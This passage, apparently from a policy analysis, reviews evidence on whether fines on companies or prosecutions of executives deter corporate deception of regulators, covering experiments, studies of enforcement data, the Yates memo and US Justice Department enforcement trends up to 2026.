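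| Who pays the penalty | Admission of fault | Fine | Obeyed the rule | Complied fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Large | 100.0% | 48.2% |
| Manager | Yes | Small | 100.0% | 49.3% |
| Manager | No | Large | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| Manager | No | Small | 91.4% | 31.0% |
| Company | Yes | Large | 96.5% | 38.6% |
| Company | Yes | Small | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Company | No | Large | 94.7% | 42.1% |
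| Company | No | Small | 86.9% | 39.3% |

Overall, 96.3% of participants obeyed when the manager faced the penalty, compared with 91.2% when the company did. But the advantage came mainly from requiring managers to admit fault. When managers could settle without admitting anything, about a third of participants complied fully, slightly fewer than when the company faced the penalty. When managers had to admit fault, nearly half complied fully and nobody broke the rule.

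When the company was the target, a large fine raised the share of participants who obeyed from about 87% to about 95%, but the size of the fine made much less difference when the manager was the target. This fits the theory that a fine on a company must exceed the company's gain to deter it. It also suggests that a personal penalty can work through shame even when the fine is small, an effect that a calculation based only on money would leave out.

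Sooy argues that an admission of fault leads managers to see compliance as an ethical choice rather than a financial one. When managers faced the penalty, 41% to 52% of participants described the choice as an ethical one if they would have to admit fault, compared with 27% to 31% if they would not. Of all participants who described it as ethical, 65.4% complied fully, compared with 17.6% of those who called it a business or legal choice. However, Sooy asked participants how they saw the choice only after they had made it, so some may have complied for other reasons and then described their choice in flattering terms.

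Publicity also seems to matter. In another test, Sooy told some participants that the investigation and settlement would stay private. An admission of fault still made them more likely to see the choice as ethical, but he found that this did not increase compliance. If publicity does matter, a settlement that names only the company, or lets a manager pay without admitting anything, loses much of the deterrent value of pursuing the manager.

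Only 30 of the 480 participants in Sooy's experiment broke the rule, which weakens the evidence. Nine of them faced a penalty on the manager and 21 faced a penalty on the company. In the two conditions where nobody broke the rule, Sooy had to recode a few compliant participants as violators for his statistical model to work. He also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

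The participants also had nothing at stake, since each received $1 whatever they chose. A fictional $2 million fine is much easier to accept than a real one. Sooy told those playing a targeted manager that they would be personally liable, whereas a real manager may have insurance or an employer willing to cover the cost. The experiment also did not test the threat of prison, which the SEC cannot impose.

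What people say they would do may also differ from what they do at work. In the Campbell review, studies that relied on people's own reports generally found more deterrence than studies based on official records. People may exaggerate their honesty, and when they answer a questionnaire they don't face a sales target or a boss who wants the product approved. The difference could also come from gaps in the official records, which include only the offences that someone discovered.

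Sooy's participants may have been more honest than the executives who make such decisions. He split them by their scores for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. In the half with higher scores, 10.8% broke the rule, compared with 2.0% in the other half, and the penalties had more effect on the higher-scoring half. Sooy cites research suggesting that senior executives tend to score highly on these traits, and infers that his results apply to them. He may be right, but personality scores are much weaker evidence than a test of executives would be.

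Little of this research concerns lying to a regulator. Environmental offences account for 47.8% of the effects in the Campbell review, and financial offences for 30.2%. Simpson and colleagues list the accuracy of regulatory records among the outcomes that studies measured, but do not analyse it separately.

Sooy's underwriter scenario is fairly close to deceiving a regulator, although the people misled are investors. Only 4.4% of participants in the underwriter role hid the bad news completely. Another 38.4% disclosed it in deliberately confusing language and fine print, which satisfied the law and removed any risk of a penalty. Across both scenarios, participants who expected heavy financial costs from a settlement were more likely to choose the legal minimum, while those who expected damage to their reputation and relationships were more likely to comply fully. A regulator that relies on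 fines alone may therefore receive fewer outright lies but more submissions that follow the rules and are still written to mislead.

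## Studies of how companies behaved under different liability rules

Sooy's participants had nothing at stake, so a better test would be how real companies behaved when the law or its enforcement changed. That requires a count of corporate crime before and after the change, which the American government doesn't produce. It publishes figures on robberies and assaults every year, but its last comprehensive report on white-collar crime dates from 1986. Researchers have often counted prosecutions instead, but that number can rise either because companies commit more crimes or because prosecutors decide to bring more cases.

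### Reports of misconduct while prosecutions fell

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) examines how misconduct changed as American enforcement shifted towards fines, using signs of crime that don't depend on prosecutors. Prosecutors filed 29% fewer cases against companies in 2014 than in 2004, and in 2018 they convicted only 99 companies, a record low. They also charged few executives, but fines grew until 2018. If large fines could make up for the drop in prosecutions, misconduct should not have risen.

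Lund and Sarin used three indicators:

- suspicious activity reports, which financial institutions must file when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes, counting only reports in which the suspect was an insider such as an employee or director
- customers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that oversees lenders and other financial firms
- whistleblowers' tips to the SEC, mostly about misleading company disclosures, fraudulent offerings of securities and market manipulation

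Insider reports rose between 2012 and 2019 at every agency that receives them. Customer complaints rose from 2015 to 2019 for every type of product except mortgages. Whistleblower tips increased in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018. Lund and Sarin conclude that at least part of these increases probably reflects more crime.

People may also have become more willing to report. Banks expanded their compliance departments after the 2008 financial crisis, and the complaints database and the whistleblower programme were both new. A whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC recovers in a large case, and news of multimillion-dollar awards presumably attracted more tips. Lund and Sarin acknowledge all of this, but their main reply is that the figures don't move together, as they would if only reporting habits had changed. Mortgage complaints fell after July 2016, for example, and insider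 reports began to climb in 2012 at one agency but not until 2017 at another. This is only partly reassuring, since they concede that mortgage complaints may have fallen simply because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments.

One of Lund and Sarin's examples suggests that customers complain more after misconduct makes the news. Credit card complaints from Wells Fargo customers nearly doubled in the last three months of 2016 compared with a year earlier. Lund and Sarin treat this as evidence that complaints track crime, because the increase coincided with the scandal over accounts the bank had opened without customers' permission. But the bank opened those accounts, as many as two million, between 2011 and 2015, and its chief executive had already testified about them to the Senate by the time complaints surged.

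The indicators also cover much more than lies to a regulator. The whistleblower tips come closest, since listed companies file their accounts with the SEC. Customer complaints include many ordinary grievances, and companies offered some relief in only 17% of cases. The insider reports could include cases of employees stealing from their own bank, a crime against the company rather than for its benefit.

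Even if misconduct did rise, these data can't show which part of the enforcement system failed, because prosecutions of companies and of individuals were both falling. The data also lack a comparison group, such as an industry in which executives still faced a serious risk of prosecution. Lund and Sarin's case for punishing individuals therefore rests mostly on theory and on their evidence that fines are too small.

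Among 272 listed companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2018, 51 were repeat offenders, meaning that prosecutors charged them more than once. They paid $256 million on average, about twice as much as one-time offenders, but they were so much larger that this came to 0.22% of their assets, compared with 16.84% for the others. Lund and Sarin suspect that the light fines failed to deter second offences. But larger companies may also be charged more often because they have more employees who might break the law, or because prosecutors prefer famous targets. The basic economic model also compares the fine with what the company gained, not with its size. Lund and Sarin assume that larger companies generally do more harm, but they don't measure the gain or the harm in each case.

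Lund and Sarin explain more persuasively why the largest companies get off lightly. Coffee's deterrence trap concerns companies that can't pay a large enough fine, and Lund and Sarin add companies that could pay one but will never have to. A fine of 16% of assets, close to the average for one-time offenders, would have cost Volkswagen $81 billion. Statutes often cap fines well below such sums, and prosecutors can win praise for much smaller ones. Commentators celebrated a $1 billion settlement with Wells Fargo as the most aggressive bank penalty of the Trump era, although it was only about 0.1% of the bank's assets. Like Coffee, Lund and Sarin doubt that fines lead shareholders to demand reform, and they note that a company's share price tends to rise when its fine is announced.

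All this suggests that fines alone are unlikely to deter the largest companies enough, but it doesn't show whether prosecuting executives would work better. Lund and Sarin call their data only "crude support" for the view that relying on fines has failed. They would make it an offence for senior executives to knowingly help subordinates commit a crime, including by doing nothing. They would not punish mere negligence, because they think that would make executives too cautious. Their main recommendation is that the government start measuring corporate crime.

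### What happened when prosecutors charged individuals

Proposals like this assume that prosecutors could convict many more people if they had the will and the right laws. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, tests that assumption against court records from three banking scandals since 2008. The first involved the sale of securities backed by risky mortgages. The second involved Libor, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' estimates of their borrowing costs, which traders asked colleagues to adjust in their favour. In the third, currency traders at rival banks discussed their positions before the market set a daily benchmark exchange rate.

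American and British prosecutors brought 58 criminal cases over these scandals. Buell counts 13 prison sentences and 19 convictions that survived appeal. His conviction count is now too high, because in July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known Libor defendant.

Buell contrasts this record with the federal courts as a whole, where conviction rates approach 100%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Libor conviction rate of about one in three does not measure how likely a jury is to convict. No jury decided 15 of the 42 Libor cases, which ended in a dismissal or a refused extradition or were still unresolved. Buell's list also counts some people twice, including Hayes, who appears as a British conviction and as an American dismissal.

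The individual cases are more informative than the totals because several looked very strong. In a case involving the Dutch bank Rabobank, prosecutors had chat messages in which a manager told a trader he was glad to help with the Libor figure. Several colleagues had pleaded guilty, and the jury convicted the manager and one of his staff. An appeals court then threw out the case because the main witness had studied testimony that a British regulator had compelled the two men to give.

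The case against two Deutsche Bank traders is more worrying for anyone who wants to punish misleading statements to a regulator. A jury convicted them of fraud, but in 2022 an appeals court ruled that their conduct was not fraud. The body that ran Libor had asked each bank for the rate at which it "could borrow funds". The court reasoned that if Deutsche Bank could have borrowed at the rate it submitted, the answer was not false, even if an employee had chosen it to help a trader. Two colleagues who had pleaded guilty then withdrew their pleas. Buell thinks the court was wrong. But if other courts follow the ruling, a regulator that asks a loosely worded question may receive a self-serving answer that prosecutors can't treat as a lie.

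Juries can also be sympathetic to defendants. Three currency traders who had called their chat group a "cartel" stood trial in New York, where prosecutors played a recording of one trader saying that it would all look awful "in the cold light of day". The defence lawyers argued that the traders had not hidden the essential facts and didn't think they were doing anything wrong. The jury acquitted all three in less than a day. Buell infers that jurors hesitate to imprison people for behaviour that was normal in their workplace, especially when the company set the incentives. Jury deliberations are secret, so this is a guess, but the Interstate Commerce Commission made a similar complaint about jurors in the 1890s.

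Requiring prosecutors to prove only negligence doesn't necessarily solve the problem. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, prosecutors charged BP's two most senior employees on the rig under an old maritime law that sets this lower bar. The courts ruled that the law applied to people who navigate a vessel, not to those who drill for oil. Buell also covers General Motors, Volkswagen and Boeing. In his introduction, he counts one prison sentence from more than a dozen prosecutions across the four companies, but he describes two in his account of Volkswagen.

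Buell accepts that more convictions would deter more crime, but he doubts that more charges would lead to many more convictions, because prosecutors have presumably been bringing their best cases already. If Congress paid for extra staff, the new staff would need results to justify their jobs and might pursue easy cases against junior employees. A series of highly visible acquittals could even be worse than not prosecuting, according to some theories of deterrence he cites.

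This argument is incomplete because a potential offender cares about the overall chance of conviction, which can rise even if prosecutors lose a larger share of their cases. Suppose investigators identify 30 offenders, prosecutors charge 10 of them and juries convict three. Each offender's chance of conviction is 10%. If prosecutors charge another 10 of the 30 and win only one of those cases, their success rate falls from 30% to 20%, but each offender's chance of conviction rises to about 13%.

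That is still a small gain for doubling the number of trials. In the earlier example, convicting a third of discovered offenders would not deter the manager with the $1 million bonus unless the chance of discovery rose from 10% to 30%. This supports Buell's view that the best way to increase deterrence is to detect more crimes, for instance by paying whistleblowers.

Buell's other reason for doubting that prosecutions would prevent the next scandal is that weak regulation often creates the opportunity to cheat. Traders could manipulate Libor because the banks themselves supplied the numbers to a weak and understaffed administrator. Volkswagen could cheat because the emissions test was predictable. Convicting a trader or an engineer doesn't make the benchmark or the test harder to cheat, so Buell would put more effort into designing better rules.

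His study measures convictions rather than misconduct, and it doesn't compare industries or periods that had more prosecutions with those that had fewer. He considers a large study of deterrence in business "virtually impossible", because nobody can count the crimes that go undetected. His evidence shows that prosecutors often failed to impose individual liability even when they had documents, cooperating witnesses and help from the companies, but not how much deception they would have prevented by succeeding more often.

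### Prison for price-fixing executives

Price-fixing is a useful test because American prosecutors eventually began sending executives to prison for it regularly. *Antitrust Criminal Sanctions* (Klawiter 2010) recounts how this came about. Klawiter is a lawyer who defends companies and executives in these cases, so he may be inclined to think long prison sentences unwise.

Congress made price-fixing a felony in 1974, but judges remained reluctant to jail businesspeople, and only 37% of those convicted in the 1990s served any time. The Justice Department couldn't force foreign executives to testify, so in the mid-1990s it let them avoid prison if they pleaded guilty and cooperated. For example, the chief executives of two graphite electrode makers ran a cartel together. The one who lived in the United States was sentenced to 17 months in prison and had to pay a $1.25 million fine himself.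 The other served no time, and his company paid his fine.

This changed in 1999, when a Swiss executive in a vitamins cartel agreed to serve four months in an American prison. By 2010, more than 45 executives from ten countries had submitted to American jurisdiction. Their sentences, at first three to six months, had grown to about nine. In 2004, Congress raised the maximum sentence from three years to ten.

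Klawiter reports that senior Justice Department officials consider prison the greatest deterrent to price-fixing. He also discusses a proposal by Judge Douglas Ginsburg and the law professor Joshua Wright to rely on prison for executives instead of large fines on companies. But he doesn't estimate how many cartels the threat of prison prevented, or compare companies or countries that faced it with those that didn't. Even a clear fall in price-fixing would be hard to attribute to prison, because the 2004 law that lengthened sentences also raised the maximum fine on companies from $10 million to $100 million, and prosecutors were already using another law to obtain fines above the old limit.

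The history of US price-fixing enforcement is useful mainly as evidence of how company and individual liability interact. In 1993 the Justice Department expanded its leniency programme, which spares companies that confess to price-fixing. Few companies saw its value until 1996, when the food processor Archer Daniels Midland was fined $100 million. As more companies came forward, prosecutors depended less on foreign executives for evidence and could insist that those executives go to prison. This account is the interpretation of one practitioner, Klawiter, but the sequence he describes is plausible. Arlen and Kraakman's theory predicts the same pattern, in which pressure on the company makes the threat to its managers credible.

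An employer can soften even a prison sentence by keeping the convicted executive's job open. American companies mostly dismissed convicted executives, but European and Asian companies often kept them. According to Klawiter, some foreign executives surrendered partly because refusing could have harmed their company's own deal with prosecutors, and they expected to keep their jobs. A few months in a minimum-security camp is a much lighter penalty for someone who has a job to return to. Employers would find it harder to make up for longer sentences, but Klawiter warns that longer sentences would also persuade more foreign executives to stay in their home countries, where American prosecutors can't easily reach them.

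Price-fixing and deceiving a regulator both depend on secrecy, but a cartel can cheat its customers without lying to an agency. Coffee already expected price-fixing to be easier to detect than a lie told by a single firm. Leniency probably widens this gap, because a company that hides its own test results has no partner who might confess first. The threat of prison may therefore be less credible in such cases.

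### Executives who certify the accounts

Of the three rule changes, officer certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the most relevant to lying to regulators. The chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies must certify their companies' annual and quarterly reports. These go to both the SEC and investors, so a false report deceives both. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

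Lund and Sarin praise the certification rule for involving executives more in checking the accounts and for making it easier to charge those who help falsify them. They argue from how the rule ought to work and give no figures on whether accounts became more honest. Their whistleblower data are only suggestive. Tips to the SEC, many about company disclosures, kept rising from 2011 to 2018 while the rule was in force. People evidently still suspected false reporting, but there might have been more false reporting without the rule.

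A simple comparison of accounts before and after 2002 wouldn't isolate the effect of the certification rule. The rule covers listed companies generally, so there is no obvious group of similar American companies outside it. The same Act also tightened the oversight of auditors, and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed that year, forcing its clients to find new auditors. Lund and Sarin point out that researchers have used that collapse to study how companies comply with the law. Comparing Andersen's former clients with other companies could reveal the effect of a new auditor, but not the effect of certification, because executives in both groups had to certify their accounts.

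Researchers who study accounting fraud often count restatements, in which a company corrects figures it has already published. Lund and Sarin consider these data incomplete and misleading. Restatements would be an especially poor measure of the effect of certification, because an executive who was newly afraid to sign might insist on correcting old errors. Restatements could then rise because companies had become more honest.

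### Named managers in British banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, is meant to stop senior bankers from blaming one another. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for each main part of its business, and regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. This should help most where responsibility is spread so widely that no one can be held to account, as it was at General Motors.

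Parliament backed the regime by making it a crime to knowingly risk a bank's failure. Buell found no sign by 2024 that prosecutors had used the offence against anyone. The lack of prosecutions is little evidence of whether the offence deters, because it applies only after a manager's decision has caused a bank to fail. Bankers may have become more careful, but it may also be that no bank happened to fail or that prosecutors couldn't prove what a manager knew. The offence also concerns reckless decisions rather than deception, so a banker could commit it while telling regulators the whole truth.

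The regime's other sanctions may matter more, because regulators can ban people from the industry without meeting the criminal standard of proof. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, banned 12 people over Libor for misconduct that predated the regime. In the American currency case, the Federal Reserve banned one of the three traders for life before the jury acquitted them all. Buell suggests using bans more widely, since they take away people's livelihoods and show the public that someone has been held responsible. His figures show that regulators can impose bans where prosecutors fail, but not whether the people who kept their jobs became more honest with regulators.

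## The Yates memo and the record of who gets charged

Prosecutors often can't prove which employees knew about a lie, but the company that told the lie can usually find out. In September 2015 the Justice Department tried to use this by refusing to reward any company that withheld those employees' names.

The policy answered a complaint that had been growing since the 2008 financial crisis. In case after case, a company settled a criminal case by paying a large fine and promising reforms, and prosecutors charged none of its staff. When a company accepted that a crime had occurred, critics asked who had committed it. HSBC became the best-known example. The British bank paid $1.9 billion in 2012, then a record, over money laundering and other violations, but it avoided a conviction and none of its employees faced charges. Garrett, who helps run a public registry of federal cases against companies,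 recounts this in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, which draws on that registry.

The department's written policy already favoured charging individuals. In a 2003 memo, Larry Thompson, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors that they should only rarely pass up a provable case against an individual, even when the company offered to plead guilty.

### The six directions

Sally Yates, who held the same post in 2015, issued her memo, *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing*, on 9 September. Yates (2015) calls pursuing individuals one of the most effective ways to combat corporate misconduct and puts deterrence first among its benefits, but cites no evidence for either claim. She acknowledges that responsibility in a large company can be diffuse, that senior executives may be far from the daily work in which the crime took place, and that investigators may have to reconstruct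 events from millions of documents.

She gave the department's lawyers six directions:

1. Give a company no cooperation credit unless it hands over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved.
2. Focus on individuals from the start of every investigation, civil or criminal.
3. Keep civil and criminal lawyers in regular contact, so that a person whom prosecutors can't charge may still face a civil suit.
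4. Don't let a company's settlement protect any individual, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved policy such as the leniency programme for price-fixing.
5. Don't settle with a company without a clear plan for the related individual cases, and record the reasons for any decision not to pursue someone.
6. Don't let a person's inability to pay decide whether to bring a civil suit.

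Under the memo's first direction, a company gets credit for cooperating only if it identifies everyone involved, whatever their seniority, and it can't choose which facts to disclose. It also gets no credit if it declines to find out who was involved. This matters because, as Buell observed, the law gives managers a reason to stay uninformed. Ignorance could still protect a manager from conviction under the memo, but the company would lose the credit.

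A company facing a $3 billion fine would save $750 million with a discount of just a quarter. Few managers are worth that much to their employer, so the board has a strong reason to turn in even a senior one. As in Arlen and Kraakman's self-policing model, the state gives up part of the company's penalty in return for evidence it would struggle to find alone. But executives who took part in the lie may prefer to forgo the discount or steer the investigation towards someone junior.

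Yates foresaw some of this and told prosecutors to investigate for themselves and check whether the company's account played down anyone's role. She also said that if a company settles before the individual cases are finished, the agreement should require it to keep supplying information and specify a penalty if it doesn't. Her second direction gives prosecutors another way to get evidence without relying on the executives, since a junior employee who faces charges early may agree to testify against people higher up.

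Lawyers predicted that the policy would press companies to give up attorney-client privilege, which keeps their lawyers' interviews with staff confidential. The department said it wouldn't ask them to. But an employee who expects the company to pass on the facts has less reason to be frank with its lawyers, so the company may learn less. Other critics thought the memo too weak. Rena Steinzor and Gideon Mark, both cited by Garrett, objected that it left DPAs in place, so the department could keep settling with companies in the way that had drawn complaints.

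### How the bargain changed

The strict rule lasted a little over three years. In November 2018 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein relaxed it so that companies had to identify only the people "substantially involved in or responsible for" the misconduct. He said he wanted to know who had authorised a crime and what they knew. He also disclosed that prosecutors had not always enforced the original rule because "it would have impeded resolutions and wasted resources" (quoted in Garrett). In October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco restored the requirement to name everyone involved.

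Meanwhile the department was offering companies more in return for cooperation. A 2016 pilot programme covered the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which bans bribing foreign officials. A company that reported a bribe, cooperated fully and gave up the profits from it could now escape prosecution, even if prosecutors had a good case. The department made the programme permanent in 2017. It had said the pilot would help it prosecute people whose conduct might otherwise stay hidden, but Garrett found no evidence that it did.

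The exchange did not always lead to charges against individuals. In 2016 the department declined to charge Johnson Controls and praised it for providing all the facts it knew about the individuals responsible. The company had parted with 16 employees, including senior executives at its Chinese subsidiary, but American prosecutors charged none of them. Garrett suggests they may have been beyond the reach of American courts. He found no charges against individuals in any of the eight cases the department declined in 2017 and 2018. The first declined case with such charges came in 2019, when prosecutors spared the technology company Cognizant but indicted its former president and former chief legal officer. The department dropped those charges in 2025.

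In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, issued a new plan for white-collar cases. According to Paul Weiss, it shifted the division towards fraud that harms the American public and conduct that threatens national security, with more attention to tariff fraud and companies that support drug cartels. It also widened the rewards for companies that report themselves. National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026) describes this as the template for the policy the whole department adopted on 10 March 2026.

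That policy covers every corporate criminal case except antitrust. Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, said it encourages companies to come forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". A company that qualifies for a declination must still give up its gains and compensate victims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*, so it can't keep what it gained by lying just because it later confesses.

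The department announced the first declination under the policy nine days later, and the case followed the intended exchange. The department declined to prosecute Balt SAS, a French medical device maker, over alleged bribery and revealed an indictment of two individuals the same day, as *DOJ Issues First Resolution Under Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports.

In the latest change, on 1 October 2026, Colin McDonald, who heads the department's new fraud division, told its prosecutors to give "great weight" to ten factors when deciding how to treat a company. Mondaq's *DOJ Raises The Stakes On Corporate Fraud Enforcement* lists first whether management knew of the scheme or took part in it, and second, concealment from government agencies or auditors. Because these factors apply to cases against companies, they could increase the penalties a company faces for deceiving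 an agency even if no manager is put on trial.

### Whom prosecutors charged

Garrett measured the effect of the Yates memo by checking how often prosecutors charged at least one individual alongside a company that signed a deferred prosecution agreement or a non-prosecution agreement.

| Period | Company agreements | Agreements with individuals charged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | 255 | 89 | 35% |
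| 2001–2014 | 306 | 104 | 34% |
| 2001–2018 | 497 | 134 | 27% |
| 2017–2018 only | 47 | 15 | 32% |

The drop to 27% seems to reflect an unusual year, 2015, more than any backfiring of the memo. That year the department signed a large batch of NPAs with small and medium-sized Swiss banks that had helped Americans avoid tax. None of those agreements came with charges against individuals, partly because the people were abroad. They also pull down the rate for 2015 to 2018, when prosecutors charged individuals in only about one agreement in six. With 2015 left out, as in the last row of the table, the rate is 32%, close to the earlier one. Garrett concludes that the memo made no meaningful difference and that charging may, if anything, have declined.

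His data can't rule out a modest improvement. With only 47 agreements in 2017 and 2018, chance alone could easily move the share by ten percentage points in either direction. Many of the investigations behind those agreements also probably began before the memo.

Garrett also looked at listed companies that prosecutors had convicted or charged, in case the memo had worked better there. Prosecutors charged individuals in 31 of 125 of these cases (25%) up to 2012 and in 48 of 169 (28%) up to 2018, which he calls a negligible difference. But the second figure includes all the older cases, which hides most of any recent change. If the two counts are comparable, prosecutors charged individuals alongside 17 of the 44 companies added after 2012, or 39%. That is a noticeable rise, but some of it may have come before the memo was issued in September 2015, so it isn't good evidence that the memo worked.

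Most of the people charged were not senior. Of the 414 individuals prosecuted in connection with agreements up to 2014, 26 were chief executives, 28 were chief financial officers, 13 were presidents and 59 were vice presidents, together about 30% of the total. Prosecutors therefore charged the chief executive in at most about 8% of the 306 cases. Some of the chief executives who weren't charged may have had nothing to do with the crime, but the counts don't show how many.

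The mix may have shifted slightly after 2014. By 2018 Garrett's totals had risen to 34 chief executives, 30 finance chiefs and 17 presidents, an increase of 14 across the three posts. Garrett says prosecutors charged 59 people in all over those four years, but his running total rises by only 33, from 414 to 447. On either figure, the top posts made up a larger share than their earlier 16%. The numbers are too small and too inconsistent to show that the memo led prosecutors to charge people in higher posts.

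A charge also does not guarantee a conviction, as Buell's record of the banking scandals showed. Garrett gives the further example of Barclays. In 2018 the department declined to charge the bank over currency trades that took advantage of a client, Hewlett-Packard, and the bank compensated the client. In 2019 a judge ordered the acquittal of a Barclays currency trader. Individuals can receive lenient agreements too. In January 2026 the department gave a DPA to the chief executive of a technology contractor whom it had charged with defrauding the SEC, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Common Dreams (2026).

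These rates look low compared with what deterrence requires in theory. In the earlier worked example, deterring the manager required a conviction in more than half of discovered cases, or in about one in six if the company policed itself. Garrett's rate of about a third lies between the two, but it counts cases in which prosecutors charged anyone, so the chance of convicting the particular manager who decided to lie must have been lower.

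### Why the memo is a poor test of deterrence

Garrett's counts don't show that charging individuals fails to deter. They record what prosecutors did, and he doesn't measure how much companies lied before or after 2015. Even if companies were found to have deceived regulators exactly as often in 2018 as in 2014, that would be little evidence against deterrence. Prosecutors charged individuals at about the same rate in both years, so there was hardly any change in punishment whose effect a researcher could detect.

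The memo's publicity might still have deterred some executives, because people respond to the risk they perceive and defence lawyers were warning their clients about the new policy. Any such effect would probably have faded as it became clear that little had changed.

The history is better evidence of how hard such a policy is to carry out. A deputy attorney general can set priorities with a memo, but prosecutors still have to prove what a person knew and settle cases with the staff they have. Garrett notes that the department's charging policies are only guidelines. He had predicted that the memo would be largely aspirational, and Rosenstein's admission about enforcement supports that prediction. He therefore wants a permanent corporate crime unit with its own staff, like the one that handles foreign bribery.

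### The record up to 2026

Prosecutors opened 85,645 new federal cases in 2025, 5.5% more than in 2024, but over half concerned immigration. *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* (Wiggins, 2026) uses TRAC's figures to report that white-collar prosecutions fell to their lowest level in at least four decades. These totals include many frauds unrelated to large companies.

The fall began before the current administration. Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* uses Sentencing Commission data to show that the Justice Department successfully prosecuted only 80 companies in fiscal 2024, 29% fewer than the year before and the fewest in three decades. Public Citizen advocates tougher enforcement, but here it was criticizing a Democratic administration.

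Hinton and Huffman (2026), of the consultancy Brattle, offer a narrower count that is closer to the crimes at issue here. In *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025*, they tallied financial fraud cases brought by the department's Fraud Section and by federal prosecutors in Manhattan, treating all the announcements about one scheme as a single case. They found 51 cases in 2025, compared with a ten-year average of 73. The count fell for the third year in a row, to its lowest of the decade. The drop was steeper in the Fraud Section (30%) than in Manhattan (8%).

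The department's own figures look much stronger. *2025 DOJ Fraud Section Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's summary of the section's annual report, says the numbers of individuals charged, individuals convicted and corporate resolutions were all in line with 2024. Reuters' summary, *2025 DOJ Criminal Division Fraud Section year in review* (2026), says many of these numbers were at or near historical highs. Stanford, Cooper and colleagues, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, say the section's report contradicts claims that fraud enforcement is declining.

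Both sets of figures can be right, because they count different things. The Fraud Section includes health care fraud, which has been growing and which Hinton and Huffman leave out. It also counts people, so one scheme with ten defendants adds ten to its total and one to theirs. In 2025 the section had a record 200 lawyers, but Hinton and Huffman estimate that the number working on traditional financial fraud fell from 45 to 30. The FBI was also moving agents away from white-collar work.

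How to count cases against companies is more debatable. The Fraud Section reported 16 corporate actions in 2025, up from 13. Hinton and Huffman reduce this to 12 by removing a duplicate and three indictments, to match how they counted earlier years. This makes the comparison fairer, but indictments are harsher than settlements, so leaving them out makes enforcement look weaker than it was. Their finding about the mix of cases is harder to dispute. Half of the 12 came from the units for health care fraud and for health and safety, while foreign bribery produced one resolution, down from an average of five a year over the previous five years. Prosecutions of individuals tied to the section's bribery and financial fraud cases against companies have fallen markedly since 2019. This decline matters most for the department's claim to be pursuing individuals, and it shows no sign of executives facing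 more charges as their companies face fewer.

The move away from financial fraud has some benefits as well as drawbacks for prosecuting lies to regulators. The health and safety unit began with 23 prosecutors who specialise in food, drugs and product safety, where agencies depend heavily on what manufacturers report. Their impact depends on which cases their superiors let them bring.

In July 2026 Dave Michaels and Sadie Gurman of the *Wall Street Journal* examined whether the department was prosecuting more executives to make up for charging fewer companies. According to Daitzman's summary in *How Corporations Are Beating the Rap Under Trump*, they found that cases against both companies and executives had fallen, though he gives only examples for executives, not totals. By then 12 companies had pleaded guilty in 2026 and at least six had signed DPAs, according to the passages that Common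 Dreams quotes. In three investigations the department charged neither the company nor any individual, even though prosecutors believed that managers or executives had been involved.

One of the three concerned Alibaba, the Chinese online marketplace. It and a payment company signed NPAs and agreed to pay a combined $600 million over sales of illegal medicines, pill presses and other goods. Another concerned EagleBank, a Maryland lender that agreed to pay over $9.7 million for failures connected to a fraud that cost a different bank nearly $6.3 million.

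The third, Abbott Laboratories, comes closest to a case of deceiving a regulator. IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Drops Corporate Crime Investigations, Giving Major Companies a Free Pass* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that prosecutors investigating a baby formula plant linked to dangerous bacteria had considered a charge of misleading the government. They had also considered a misdemeanour under the food and drug law, which earlier prosecutors used to convict Dotterweich and Park without proving what the two men knew. The department chose civil penalties. If the account is accurate, the difficulty of proving knowledge probably does not fully explain that choice, at least for the misdemeanour.

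Tysen Duva, who heads the Criminal Division, told the *Journal* that the outcomes were "driven by the facts, the evidence, and the law". The department keeps its internal recommendations confidential, so outsiders can't compare his statement with what its prosecutors advised. A spokesperson told Law360 that helping with immigration enforcement had not harmed the department's ability to prosecute white-collar crime.

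Some fall in cases is normal when a new administration replaces senior staff and sets new priorities. Eugene Soltes, who studies corporate misconduct at Harvard Business School, told Mother Jones (*The many ways Trump is kneecapping white-collar crime enforcement*, 2026) that the current drop goes beyond that and seems to result directly from policy. The article also cites an analysis that found the SEC had started only five cases against companies in the first half of the fiscal year, the fewest for that period in at least 16 years. Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026) reports that the administration has cancelled enforcement actions it inherited against 205 corporations.

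Much of the recent fall in cases is more likely due to less enforcement than to fewer companies lying, because staff are moving to other work and officials have announced a lighter approach.

The 2026 policy will make Garrett's measure harder to interpret, because a company that receives a declination signs no DPA or NPA and drops out of his main count. Suppose 100 companies settle and prosecutors charge individuals in 30 of those cases. If the department instead declined 40 of the other 70 cases, 60 agreements would remain, and the share with individuals charged would rise from 30% to 50%. The department could then report great progress on individual accountability even though it had charged no additional people.

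## Volkswagen: fines, convicted engineers and managers, and an untried chief executive

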